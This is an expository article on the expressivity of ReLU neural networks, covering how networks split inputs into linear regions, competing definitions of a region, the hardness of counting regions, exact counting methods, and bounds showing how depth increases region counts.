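# Expressivity measures of neural networks: what counting linear regions, holes and curve lengths can and cannot show

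## Background: how a network divides its inputs, and what expressivity and generalisation mean

An artificial neural network is a function built from many copies of a simple unit called a neuron. Training adjusts the neurons' numerical settings until the function fits a set of examples. Researchers who study expressivity ask which functions a given arrangement of neurons can compute, and how complicated those functions can be. A network built from one very common kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided pieces and computes one linear formula on each. Theorists can therefore measure the network's complexity by counting the pieces, or by related quantities such as how much the network stretches a curve. In much of this work, researchers have tried to find out whether such quantities explain why networks with many layers do so well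 in practice.

### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each number in its input list x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. The total w·x + b is the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU neuron uses σ(z) = max(0, z), so it outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The neuron is "on" when its pre-activation is positive and "off" when it is not.

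A feedforward network arranges its neurons in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The depth of a network is the number of layers, but conventions for counting them differ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) includes the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) counts only hidden layers, so the same network has depth 1. The output layer normally has weights and biases but no ReLU. The parameters of a network are all its weights and biases, and even a small network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and six neurons, and a single output has 53 of them.

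Without a nonlinear activation function such as the ReLU, a network of any depth reduces to a single affine function (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). An affine function multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector; with one input and one output, its graph is a straight line. Each layer would be affine, and feeding one affine function into another gives a third affine function.

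### Why the whole network is piecewise linear

Take a network with two hidden layers, where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the matrices of weights and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the vectors of biases:

f(x) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Pick an input and write down which neurons are on and which are off. This list is the activation pattern of that input. For every input with the same pattern, each ReLU does one of two simple things: it copies its pre-activation or it outputs zero. Both amount to multiplying by 1 or by 0, so diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, can replace the ReLUs:

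f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Only matrix products and additions remain, so f is affine on that set of inputs, with slope W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many such formulas. At the boundary between two patterns, the neuron that switches has pre-activation zero. Copying that value and replacing it by zero give the same result, so the function does not jump. The network therefore computes a continuous piecewise linear function. ("Linear" is the usual term in the literature, though "affine" would be exact.) *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) derives the same result in one step from the facts that the ReLU is continuous and piecewise linear and that composition preserves both properties.

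*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) also counts pieces, for functions of a single variable. Suppose f has k linear pieces and g has l. The sum f + g can change slope only where f or g does, so it has at most k + l pieces. As x moves along one piece of g, the value g(x) may pass through all k pieces of f, so the composition f(g(x)) can have up to kl pieces. Stacking layers can therefore multiply the number of pieces, whereas neurons within the same layer only add to it.

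### The tent, worked by hand

Two ReLU neurons and an output layer are enough to show all of this. The tent function is

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1/2.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | t(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| x between 0 and 1/2 | on | off | 2x | 2 |
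| x above 1/2 | on | on | 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x | −2 |

On the interval from 0 to 1, the graph rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. At x = 0.3 only the first neuron is on, and t = 0.6. At x = 0.8 both are on, and t = 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Two neurons could in principle have four on/off patterns, but no input turns the first off and the second on, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1/2. The weights of a network with N neurons typically rule out many of the 2^N patterns in the same way.

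The pattern can change without the slope changing. If the second neuron's output weight were 0 instead of −4, the neuron would still switch on at 1/2, but the slope would stay at 2. This is one reason the literature has competing definitions of a region.

The formula 2 − 2x is negative when x > 1. Telgarsky's version of the tent, which also appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), applies one more ReLU to the whole expression, which sets those negative values to zero and changes nothing for x between 0 and 1. The tent maps inputs from 0 to 1 to outputs from 0 to 1, so the output of one tent can be the input of another. The best-known results on depth rely on composing functions repeatedly in this way.

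### Straight lines first, bent lines after

With two inputs, the pieces are areas of a plane. A first-layer neuron switches where w·x + b = 0, so it cuts the plane in two along a straight line. A second-layer neuron's pre-activation is affine only within each area that the first-layer lines mark out. Its switching boundary is straight inside each area but bends where it crosses a first-layer line, because the coefficients change there.

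A small case shows the turning. Let the inputs be x and y, let the first layer consist of ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and give a second-layer neuron the pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1. The first layer cuts the plane along the two axes. The second-layer boundary then depends on the quadrant:

- where x and y are both positive, it is the diagonal x + y = 1;
- where only y is positive, it is the horizontal line y = 1;
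- where only x is positive, it is the vertical line x = 1;
- where both are negative, the pre-activation is −1 throughout, so there is no boundary at all.

Together, these form one line that runs in from the left at height 1, turns diagonally downwards at the vertical axis, and turns straight down at the horizontal axis. The line splits three of the four quadrants in two, which makes seven areas in all.

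In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) drew how a network with three hidden layers of four neurons each divides its inputs. The first layer's boundaries are four straight lines, second-layer boundaries bend at those lines, and third-layer boundaries bend at the boundaries of both earlier layers. Every area with a single activation pattern is still convex, because within it each neuron contributes one straight-line condition.

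With more than two inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The switching boundary of a later neuron is usually called a bent hyperplane. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that, despite its name, a bent hyperplane can intersect itself or fall into separate parts. For example, a second-layer neuron can form the pre-activation |x| − 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, which is zero on two parallel lines. A bent boundary can also cut more regions than a straight one. In an example from the same paper, three boundaries form seven regions and a fourth cuts six of them in two. A straight line could have cut at most four, because it crosses each of three other lines at most once.

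In degenerate cases, the boundary can fill a whole region of the input space. If the bias in the quadrant example were 0 instead of −1, the pre-activation would be zero on the whole lower-left quadrant, so the boundary would include that quadrant. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) treats such cases carefully. Hanin and Rolnick set them aside because the weights and biases that produce them have probability zero under any continuous random choice.

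### Decision regions, test error and the generalisation gap

A classifier turns the network's numerical output into a label. With two classes, it compares a single output with a threshold. With more than two, the network has one output per class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest output. A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same label.

Decision regions differ from linear pieces, as the tent shows. If x is labelled 1 when t(x) is at least 1/2, the threshold Telgarsky uses, and 0 otherwise, then the decision region for label 1 runs from 1/4 to 3/4. The region for label 0 consists of two intervals, from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1. The tent's two linear pieces meet at 1/2, in the middle of the region for label 1, and the label changes halfway along each piece, at 1/4 and 3/4.

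Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The training error is the average error on those examples, which for a classifier is the share it labels wrongly. The test error is the average error on separate examples not used in training. It estimates what Berner and colleagues call the risk, the expected error on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. A classifier with 1% training error and 4% test error has an estimated gap of three percentage points. A small gap does not imply a low error, since a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap near zero and a test error near 90%.

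Expressivity affects these errors in two opposing ways. A richer set of computable functions is more likely to contain one close to the truth, but it also contains more functions that fit the training examples and fail elsewhere. Berner and colleagues give the extreme case of a network with one hidden layer and as many neurons in that layer as training examples, which can reproduce any labels on those examples, right or wrong. The ability to fit training data therefore cannot by itself explain good performance on new data.

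### Random starting weights

Gradient descent needs a starting point, and practitioners draw it at random. The scale of the draw matters, because a deep network multiplies by one weight matrix after another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the scale that suits ReLU. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and its weights are independent with mean zero. The variance of its pre-activation is then n times the variance of a weight times the average squared input. Each input is the output of an earlier ReLU, which discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so its average square is half the variance of the earlier pre-activation. From one layer to the next the variance therefore changes by the factor

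½ · n · (variance of a weight).

Setting this factor to 1 keeps signals from exploding or dying out and gives each weight a variance of 2/n. This is He initialisation, which in its original form also starts all biases at zero.

The older "Xavier" rule was derived for linear neurons and sets the variance of the weights to 1/n, so in a ReLU network the variance of the signal halves at every layer. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 30-layer network under each rule. It learned under their rule and stalled completely under the older one. A 22-layer network learned under both rules, and although it started learning earlier under theirs, they saw no clear difference in final accuracy.

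When all biases are zero, every first-layer line passes through the origin, and a network with a single input can change slope only at zero. This is a problem for counting linear pieces, so the experiments in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) used He-initialised weights with random biases of variance 10⁻⁶.

### What expressivity means, and three questions about it

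Raghu and colleagues describe expressivity as the way a network's architecture (its depth, width and type of layer) affects the functions it can compute. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. The important difference between architectures is therefore usually how many neurons or parameters they need for a function of a given complexity, rather than whether they can approximate it at all.

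"The functions a network computes" can mean three things, which Hanin and Rolnick sketch as nested sets. The outermost set contains every function that some choice of weights produces. The innermost set is much smaller and contains the functions that networks with random starting weights usually compute. The middle set contains the functions that gradient descent has a realistic chance of finding. Any measure of complexity therefore has a maximum over all weights, a typical value at random weights and a value after training, and a theorem about one of these may not hold for the others.

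For example, the weights in the formula above produce the tent, but a random network of the same size is very unlikely to resemble it. A neuron with one input changes slope at −b/w. With He weights and biases of variance 10⁻⁶, this point lies more than 1/2 away from zero in fewer than one in a thousand draws. Whether training would move the kink to 1/2 depends on the data and on the path that gradient descent takes.

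Theorists have disputed how well the maximum number of linear regions predicts the number in a network with random or trained weights. Raghu and colleagues objected that proofs of the power of depth relied on hand-picked weights, with no evidence that trained networks ever resemble these constructions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). They argued that a sufficiently small change to the weights does not destroy any linear region, so a network with randomly drawn weights has a positive chance of matching the count of any hand-built network. They conceded that this chance may be very small, and without a lower bound on it, the argument does not establish how many regions a random network typically has.

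### Three families of measure and the hope behind them

The first family counts linear regions, the pieces of input space on which the network computes one affine function. The tent has two between 0 and 1. The second measures length distortion, the length of a curve after it passes through the network divided by its length before. For the tent this is 2, because the output goes from 0 up to 1 and back as the input goes from 0 to 1. The third is topological and counts the connected components and holes of a decision region. For example, the region that the tent labels 0 consists of two separate stretches.

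Researchers hoped such measures would explain the success of deep networks, which theory had not yet done. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network, clearly won the ImageNet image recognition competition, and by 2014, as Montúfar and colleagues observed, practitioners often used more than five layers. The universal approximation theorem gave no reason to prefer deep networks, since one hidden layer already suffices. Region counts seemed to provide one, because the maximum number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth while the number of neurons grows only linearly. Montúfar and colleagues used the count to measure a model's flexibility and illustrated it with two trained classifiers, each with twenty hidden neurons. The classifier with two layers of ten followed the target boundary more closely, and with more linear pieces, than the one with a single layer of twenty.

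One picture of one task is weak evidence. Besides a large maximum number of pieces, the explanation requires that useful tasks need functions with very many pieces and that training finds such functions. Hanin and Rolnick cite Ba and Caruana's finding that shallow networks can often learn to imitate trained deep ones. This counts against the claim that useful tasks need so many pieces, because it suggests that the functions deep networks learn in practice may not use the full expressive power of their depth.

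## What counts as a linear region, and how hard regions are to count

The literature has no single definition of a linear region, so two researchers can count the regions of the same network correctly and report different numbers. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) collected six definitions from earlier papers, no two of them equivalent.

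### Six definitions

| Name | What one region is | Some works that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern | Raghu and colleagues |
| Proper activation region | an activation region that is full-dimensional (in a plane, one that has area) | Hanin and Rolnick; Huchette and colleagues |
| Convex region | one piece in the smallest possible division of the input space into full-dimensional convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with the function affine on each | *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* |
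| Open connected region | an open connected set on which the function is affine and which no larger such set contains | Hanin and Rolnick |
| Closed connected region | the same with a closed, full-dimensional set | Montúfar and colleagues |
| Affine region | all inputs at which the function agrees with one affine formula, in one part or several, provided they include a full-dimensional part | *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* |

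Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the weights, since they refer to individual neurons. The other four depend only on the function that the network computes. For any network, the six counts come in a fixed order:

affine ≤ closed connected ≤ open connected ≤ convex ≤ proper activation ≤ activation

An affine region can consist of several connected parts. A closed region can be connected only through a single point, in which case the open regions inside it are separate. A connected region that is not convex has to be divided into several convex pieces. The proper activation regions divide the space into convex pieces, so there are at least as many of them as there are pieces in the smallest such division. Activation regions also include lower-dimensional ones, such as a line in a plane.

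Because of this order, an upper bound on the number of activation regions holds for all six counts, and so does a lower bound on the number of affine regions. An upper bound on the number of affine regions does not limit the number of activation regions.

Stargalla and colleagues illustrate the differences with the function max(−y, min(0, −x)). The first layer of their network computes a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(y) and c = ReLU(−y). The second layer computes ReLU(b − a − c), ReLU(b) and ReLU(c), and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. In the patterns below, 1 means a unit is on and 0 means it is off.

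| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 010 | 110 | 0 |
| x > 0, y > x | 110 | 110 | −x |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | 110 | 010 | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | 101 | 001 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | 001 | 001 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 000 | 000 | 0 |
| x > 0, y = 0 | 100 | 000 | 0 |

Each of the seven rows is an activation region. The last two are half-lines, so only the other five are proper activation regions. Three of those five share the formula −y and join into one connected area, so there are three open connected regions. That area has an inward corner at the origin, so it must be cut in two to make convex regions, for instance along the negative y-axis, which gives four convex regions in total. There are also three closed connected regions and three affine regions.

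The three counts that coincide here can differ for other functions. Telgarsky's version of the tent, which applies a ReLU to the whole expression, is zero both to the left of 0 and to the right of 1, so it has four connected regions but only three affine ones. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. Those quadrants form one closed connected region but two open ones.

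### One function, several activation counts

The original tent, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), has three activation regions on the whole line. Adding two identical neurons, ReLU(x − 1/4), with output weights 1 and −1 doesn't change the function, because they cancel. But the activation pattern now also changes at x = 1/4, so there are four activation regions. Each further pair at a new position adds another region. A network that computes this function can therefore have arbitrarily many activation regions.

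With one hidden layer, it is easy to tell which switches produce a kink in the function. Neurons that switch on the same hyperplane have pre-activations that are multiples of a common affine function. If each neuron has multiple c and output weight a, crossing the hyperplane changes the slope in proportion to the sum of a·|c| over these neurons. The kink disappears exactly when this sum is zero, which almost never happens with random weights.

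Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, count activation patterns and say that counting maximal connected regions would give a different result only in a few degenerate cases, but in deeper networks the difference is not limited to such cases. For example, a network's output can be the ReLU of a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1. The neuron's bent boundary and the first-layer boundaries divide the plane into seven areas. The neuron is off in four of them, and the output is 0 in all four, so they merge and the seven activation regions give only four connected ones. They still merge after a small change to the weights, because the neuron stays off across nearly all of the merged area. The same happens in any network wherever a whole layer is off, since the output is then constant whatever the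 earlier layers do.

Mixed-up definitions have led to mistakes. Wang tried to count closed connected regions in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* by merging activation regions that touch and share a formula. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this misses cases where a closed connected region also includes a thin slice of its neighbour, and that with a small repair the algorithm counts open connected regions instead. They also corrected an error in the conference version of their own paper. It treated the open connected regions as the unique smallest family of open connected pieces that covers the space, but for an affine function the plane with one point removed serves as well as the whole plane.

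### How hard counting is with one hidden layer

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (here, the length of the list of weights). NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. #P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of problems where the task is to count such proofs. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the corresponding class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any such problem.

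For a network with one hidden layer, the test with a·|c| decides in polynomial time whether the function has more than one region. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem that Linial had already shown to be #P-hard: counting the cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides space. They turn the hyperplanes into a network that computes

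f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_m·x),

with the signs of the weight vectors chosen so that all m neurons are on in one particular cell. On each cell, the slope of f is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on.

If two cells had the same slope, the sums that give their slopes would still be equal after removing the neurons that are on in both cells. But the dot product of a point inside the first cell with what remains of the first sum is a sum of positive numbers, and its dot product with what remains of the second is a sum of negative numbers, so the two cannot be equal. Every cell therefore has its own affine formula, and counting regions amounts to counting cells.

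This result concerns the worst case. With random weights and biases, the hyperplanes are in general position with probability 1, and a simple formula gives the count from the number of neurons and inputs. The hard cases are arrangements in which many hyperplanes share intersections, as when all the biases are zero.

### Two hidden layers and more

With a second hidden layer, even deciding whether a network has more than one region becomes NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Wang had proved this for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues brought it down to two hidden layers by encoding the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-hard problem, in a network. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂". Writing 1 for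 true and 0 for false, they build the network from three parts:

- For each clause, a first-layer neuron outputs 0 at assignments that satisfy the clause and 1 at assignments that violate it. For "x₁ or not x₂" this is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂)).
- Further first-layer neurons build a function T(x) that is zero at every assignment of 0s and 1s and negative everywhere else. Without it, setting every variable to 1/2 would pass any clause with two or more variables.
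- A single second-layer neuron computes ReLU(T(x) + ε − the sum of the clause outputs), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the output is ε at that assignment and 0 far away, so the network has at least two regions. If none does, the output is 0 everywhere and the network has one region. A fast test for a second region would therefore solve satisfiability. Testing for a second activation region is trivial, because a single non-zero weight in the first layer guarantees that one exists.

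A rough estimate is no easier to get in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers that has exactly 2ⁿ open connected regions around each satisfying assignment of a formula with n variables, and one region for everything else. With ten variables, the network has one region if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least 1,025 if it does. Guaranteeing an estimate within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is therefore NP-hard. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers and leave open the case of one hidden layer.

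Stargalla and colleagues also show that activation, proper activation and affine regions can be counted in polynomial space, meaning with memory that grows only polynomially. For the first two, an algorithm can go through all 2^N patterns of N neurons, test each by linear programming (optimisation under linear inequalities) and store only a running total. For affine regions, it goes through every affine formula whose coefficients are short enough to arise from the weights and looks for a pattern that produces it. Both methods take exponential time. For convex regions, they do not know of any algorithm that is certain to finish.

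The networks in these proofs are built to encode logic problems, so the proofs do not show that counting regions is as hard for networks trained on data. But having few regions would not by itself make counting easy, because deciding whether a network has one region or two is already NP-hard.

### Exact counting along a line

Counting becomes manageable on a line segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an exact method, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, set out a similar one as a short piece of pseudocode. It works as follows:

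1. Compute every first-layer pre-activation at both ends of the segment. In between, each one changes at a constant rate.
2. If a neuron's two end values p and q have opposite signs, it switches at the fraction p/(p − q) of the way along.
3. Sort the switching points and cut the segment at each of them. Within an interval no first-layer neuron switches, so the layer's outputs also change at a constant rate.
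4. Treat each interval as a new segment, use the outputs at its ends as inputs to the next layer, and repeat.
5. After the last layer, merge neighbouring intervals on which the network computes the same affine function.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's example is a toy loan network that takes a person's age and income in thousands of dollars. Its two neurons have pre-activations −1.7·age + income + 3 and 2·age − 1.3·income + 3. Consider the line segment from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The first pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, so the first neuron switches on a third of the way along. The second falls from 4 to −2, so the second neuron switches off at two thirds. These two points divide the segment into three intervals.

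To see the later steps, add a second layer with one neuron, ReLU(first output − second output):

| Fraction of the way along | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron's pre-activation | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second neuron's pre-activation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| First output minus second output | −4 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The new neuron's pre-activation changes sign only in the middle interval, where it rises from −2 to 1. It crosses zero two thirds of the way through that interval, at 5/9 of the whole segment, which makes four intervals in total. The output is 0 on the first two, so step 5 merges them and leaves three affine pieces. The pseudocode of Qi and colleagues omits this merging, so it can return a higher count than their own definition gives.

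A layer of n neurons can cut each interval into at most n + 1 parts, so the number of intervals could multiply from layer to layer. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons never switch along a given segment, and their method often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. When they applied it to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range of "weak left" along one line of approach. The usual check at sampled points had missed this stretch.

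### Planes, whole domains and integer programming

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) extended exact counting to polygons in a plane through the input space. The first layer's neurons cut the polygon along straight lines. The program computes where the lines cross, treats the crossings and the segments between them as a graph, and traces the smallest closed loops, which outline the regions. Within each region, the second layer's neurons also cut along straight lines, so the program divides the region in the same way, and it repeats this for each later layer.

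For a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, the program found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The average region had about four sides, regardless of the architecture or training data. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* proves that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs. A plane amounts to two inputs, so the measured average fits the theorem's limit of four. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still listed extending the program efficiently to slices with more dimensions as future work.

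In higher dimensions, several programs find regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. They start from one activation pattern, find which neurons' boundaries form the region's walls, cross each wall, and repeat until they find no new regions. Qi and colleagues do this inside a bounded box. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, starts from the regions' corners instead, recording for each corner whether every neuron's pre-activation is positive, negative or zero. For almost all networks, these records determine every region and how the regions fit together. A list of activation patterns is not enough to do this, since Masden gives two networks with identical lists whose regions fit together differently. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of input dimensions, which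 rules out using it on images.

Serra and colleagues count patterns by mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable z that is 0 or 1, two non-negative variables h and g, and the constraints

pre-activation = h − g,  h ≤ M·z,  g ≤ M·(1 − z),

where M is a number larger than any pre-activation can be. If z = 1, then g must be 0 and h equals the pre-activation, so the neuron is on. If z = 0, then h must be 0 and the neuron is off. Each possible setting of all the z's is an activation pattern, and the solver keeps searching after each solution until it has found them all. On a boundary, where the pre-activation is zero, z could take either value. To avoid double counting, Serra and colleagues accept only solutions in which every neuron marked as on has a strictly positive output.

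The inputs must lie in a bounded range, such as the range from 0 to 1 for pixel values in images. Serra and colleagues used a computer with 40 processors to count all the regions in that range for networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The networks had only 22 hidden neurons, in two layers, but that is enough for about 4.2 million conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons. For networks of practical size, researchers therefore count regions along lines or in planes, or rely on theorems about average counts.

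### Which networks have exact regions

Linear regions are defined for any network made only of piecewise linear parts. These include the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values. A maxout neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions, so its activation pattern must record which one is largest. The hardness results also hold for maxout networks, because these include ReLU networks as a special case. Convolutional layers are affine layers that reuse the same weights across an image, and the programs of Humayun and colleagues and of Sotoudeh and Thakur both handle them. Batch normalisation is also affine after training, because its constants are then fixed. A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, which keeps the function piecewise linear.

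Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid or the GELU common in language models, have no exact linear regions because the slopes of these functions change continuously. Researchers have proposed a generalised count for such networks, called the linear mapping number.

Attention is a further obstacle to counting linear regions in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. This step passes information between tokens (words or parts of words). It scores each token's query vector against the key vector of every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns the scores into weights proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a positive constant called the temperature. These weights also vary smoothly, so a transformer has no exact linear regions even if all its other layers use ReLUs.

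Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, recover regions by letting the softmax temperature go to zero, so that all the attention weight goes to the token with the highest score. With the keys held fixed, the space of queries divides into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can have the highest score. For N tokens, H attention heads per layer, L layers and vectors of dimension d, the maximum number of regions grows like N^(min(H, d − 1)·L). At ordinary temperatures, the same token still has the highest score in each cell, and away from the boundaries the error of the zero-temperature approximation shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls.

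In a working language model, however, the temperature is not zero and the keys change with the input. Su and Liu's figure therefore applies to an idealised version of the model, and no one can get an exact region count from the model itself. Exact counts are still possible for parts of it, such as a block of ReLU layers treated as a function of its input vector.

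## The largest possible number of regions and what it proves about depth

The regions of a particular network are hard to count, but theorists can bound the largest number an architecture allows using only the number of inputs and the width of each layer. When there are few inputs, these bounds prove that adding layers can increase the number of regions far faster than adding neurons to a single layer.

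### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, each neuron switches along one hyperplane, so the largest number of regions is the largest number of pieces into which m hyperplanes can cut the input space. A 1975 theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky gives this number. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio applied the theorem to ReLU networks in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (2013), which includes a short proof for lines in a plane.

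A plane with no lines is one region. If it already has m lines, a new line that is parallel to none of them and avoids the points where they meet will cross them at m different points. These points divide the new line into m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. Three lines drawn this way give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions, and m lines give 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

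The same argument works with more inputs. Write r(m, d) for the number of regions that m hyperplanes make in d dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old hyperplanes cut into r(m, d − 1) parts, and each part splits one region. So

r(m + 1, d) = r(m, d) + r(m, d − 1),

and the solution is

r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. The formula holds for hyperplanes in general position, the counterpart of having no parallel lines and no three lines through one point. Any other arrangement gives fewer regions.

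If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^m, so every activation pattern occurs. With few inputs, the count is far smaller. Two inputs and 96 neurons give 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions, out of about 7.9 × 10²⁸ conceivable patterns. With two inputs, doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the maximum number of regions. Extra outputs do not raise the maximum, because one output with suitable weights already changes slope wherever the hidden layer does.

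### Folding the input space

A deep network can get more regions from the same neurons by reusing them. Montúfar and colleagues start with one input and p neurons:

ReLU(x), ReLU(2(x − 1)), ReLU(2(x − 2)), …, ReLU(2(x − p + 1)).

The sum of their outputs with alternating signs, starting with a plus, is a zigzag. From x = 0 to x = 1 only the first neuron is on, and the sum rises with slope 1. At x = 1 the second neuron starts to subtract with slope 2, so the sum falls back to 0. At x = 2 the third neuron turns it upwards again. As x goes from 0 to p, the zigzag passes through every value between 0 and 1 p times.

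The next layer receives only the height of the zigzag, and each height between 0 and 1 comes from p different inputs, one on each stretch. Any kink the layer makes between those heights therefore appears on all p stretches. The alternating sum needs no extra neurons, because it is affine and the next layer's weights can absorb it.

With two inputs, half the neurons in a layer can fold one coordinate and half the other. A layer of 32 neurons then folds each coordinate into 16 stretches and places 256 squares of the input plane on top of one another. The effect resembles folding a sheet of paper and cutting it: one cut through the stack leaves a cut in every square once the sheet is unfolded. The last hidden layer does the cutting, with its hyperplanes in general position. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least n₀, the construction gives at least

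⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The earlier general construction by Pascanu and colleagues produced fewer copies because it used a separate group of n₀ neurons for each one. With two inputs, 32 neurons made 16 copies instead of 256. But they also gave a more efficient design for narrow layers. With two inputs, four neurons can compute |x| and |y|, which folds all four quadrants onto one. Two layers of four neurons reach 44 regions, while a single layer of eight reaches at most 37. With twelve neurons, three layers reach 176 regions and a single layer at most 79.

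Serra and colleagues later improved the zigzag construction. In the original, every neuron is off to the left of 0, so the zigzag is constant there and later layers cannot divide that stretch. They rearranged the neurons to give this stretch a slope too, which produces p + 1 copies instead of p. This replaces each ⌊n/n₀⌋ in the formula with ⌊n/n₀⌋ + 1 and requires layers with at least three times as many neurons as there are inputs.

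### Upper bounds

For a limit from above, take any region that the earlier layers have produced. Inside it, the next layer's boundaries are straight, so its n neurons cut the region along at most n hyperplanes, and Zaslavsky's formula limits the number of parts. Multiplying these limits over all layers gives

[C(n₁, 0) + … + C(n₁, n₀)] × … × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)].

Huchette and colleagues point out that this product is implicit in the proof by Raghu and colleagues, who stated the result as a growth rate. For layers of equal width n, the number of regions is at most of order n^(n₀L). The number of regions in the folding construction grows at the same rate when the width increases and the number of inputs and layers stays fixed. Raghu and colleagues therefore call their bound tight, although it can still differ from the construction's number of regions by a large constant factor.

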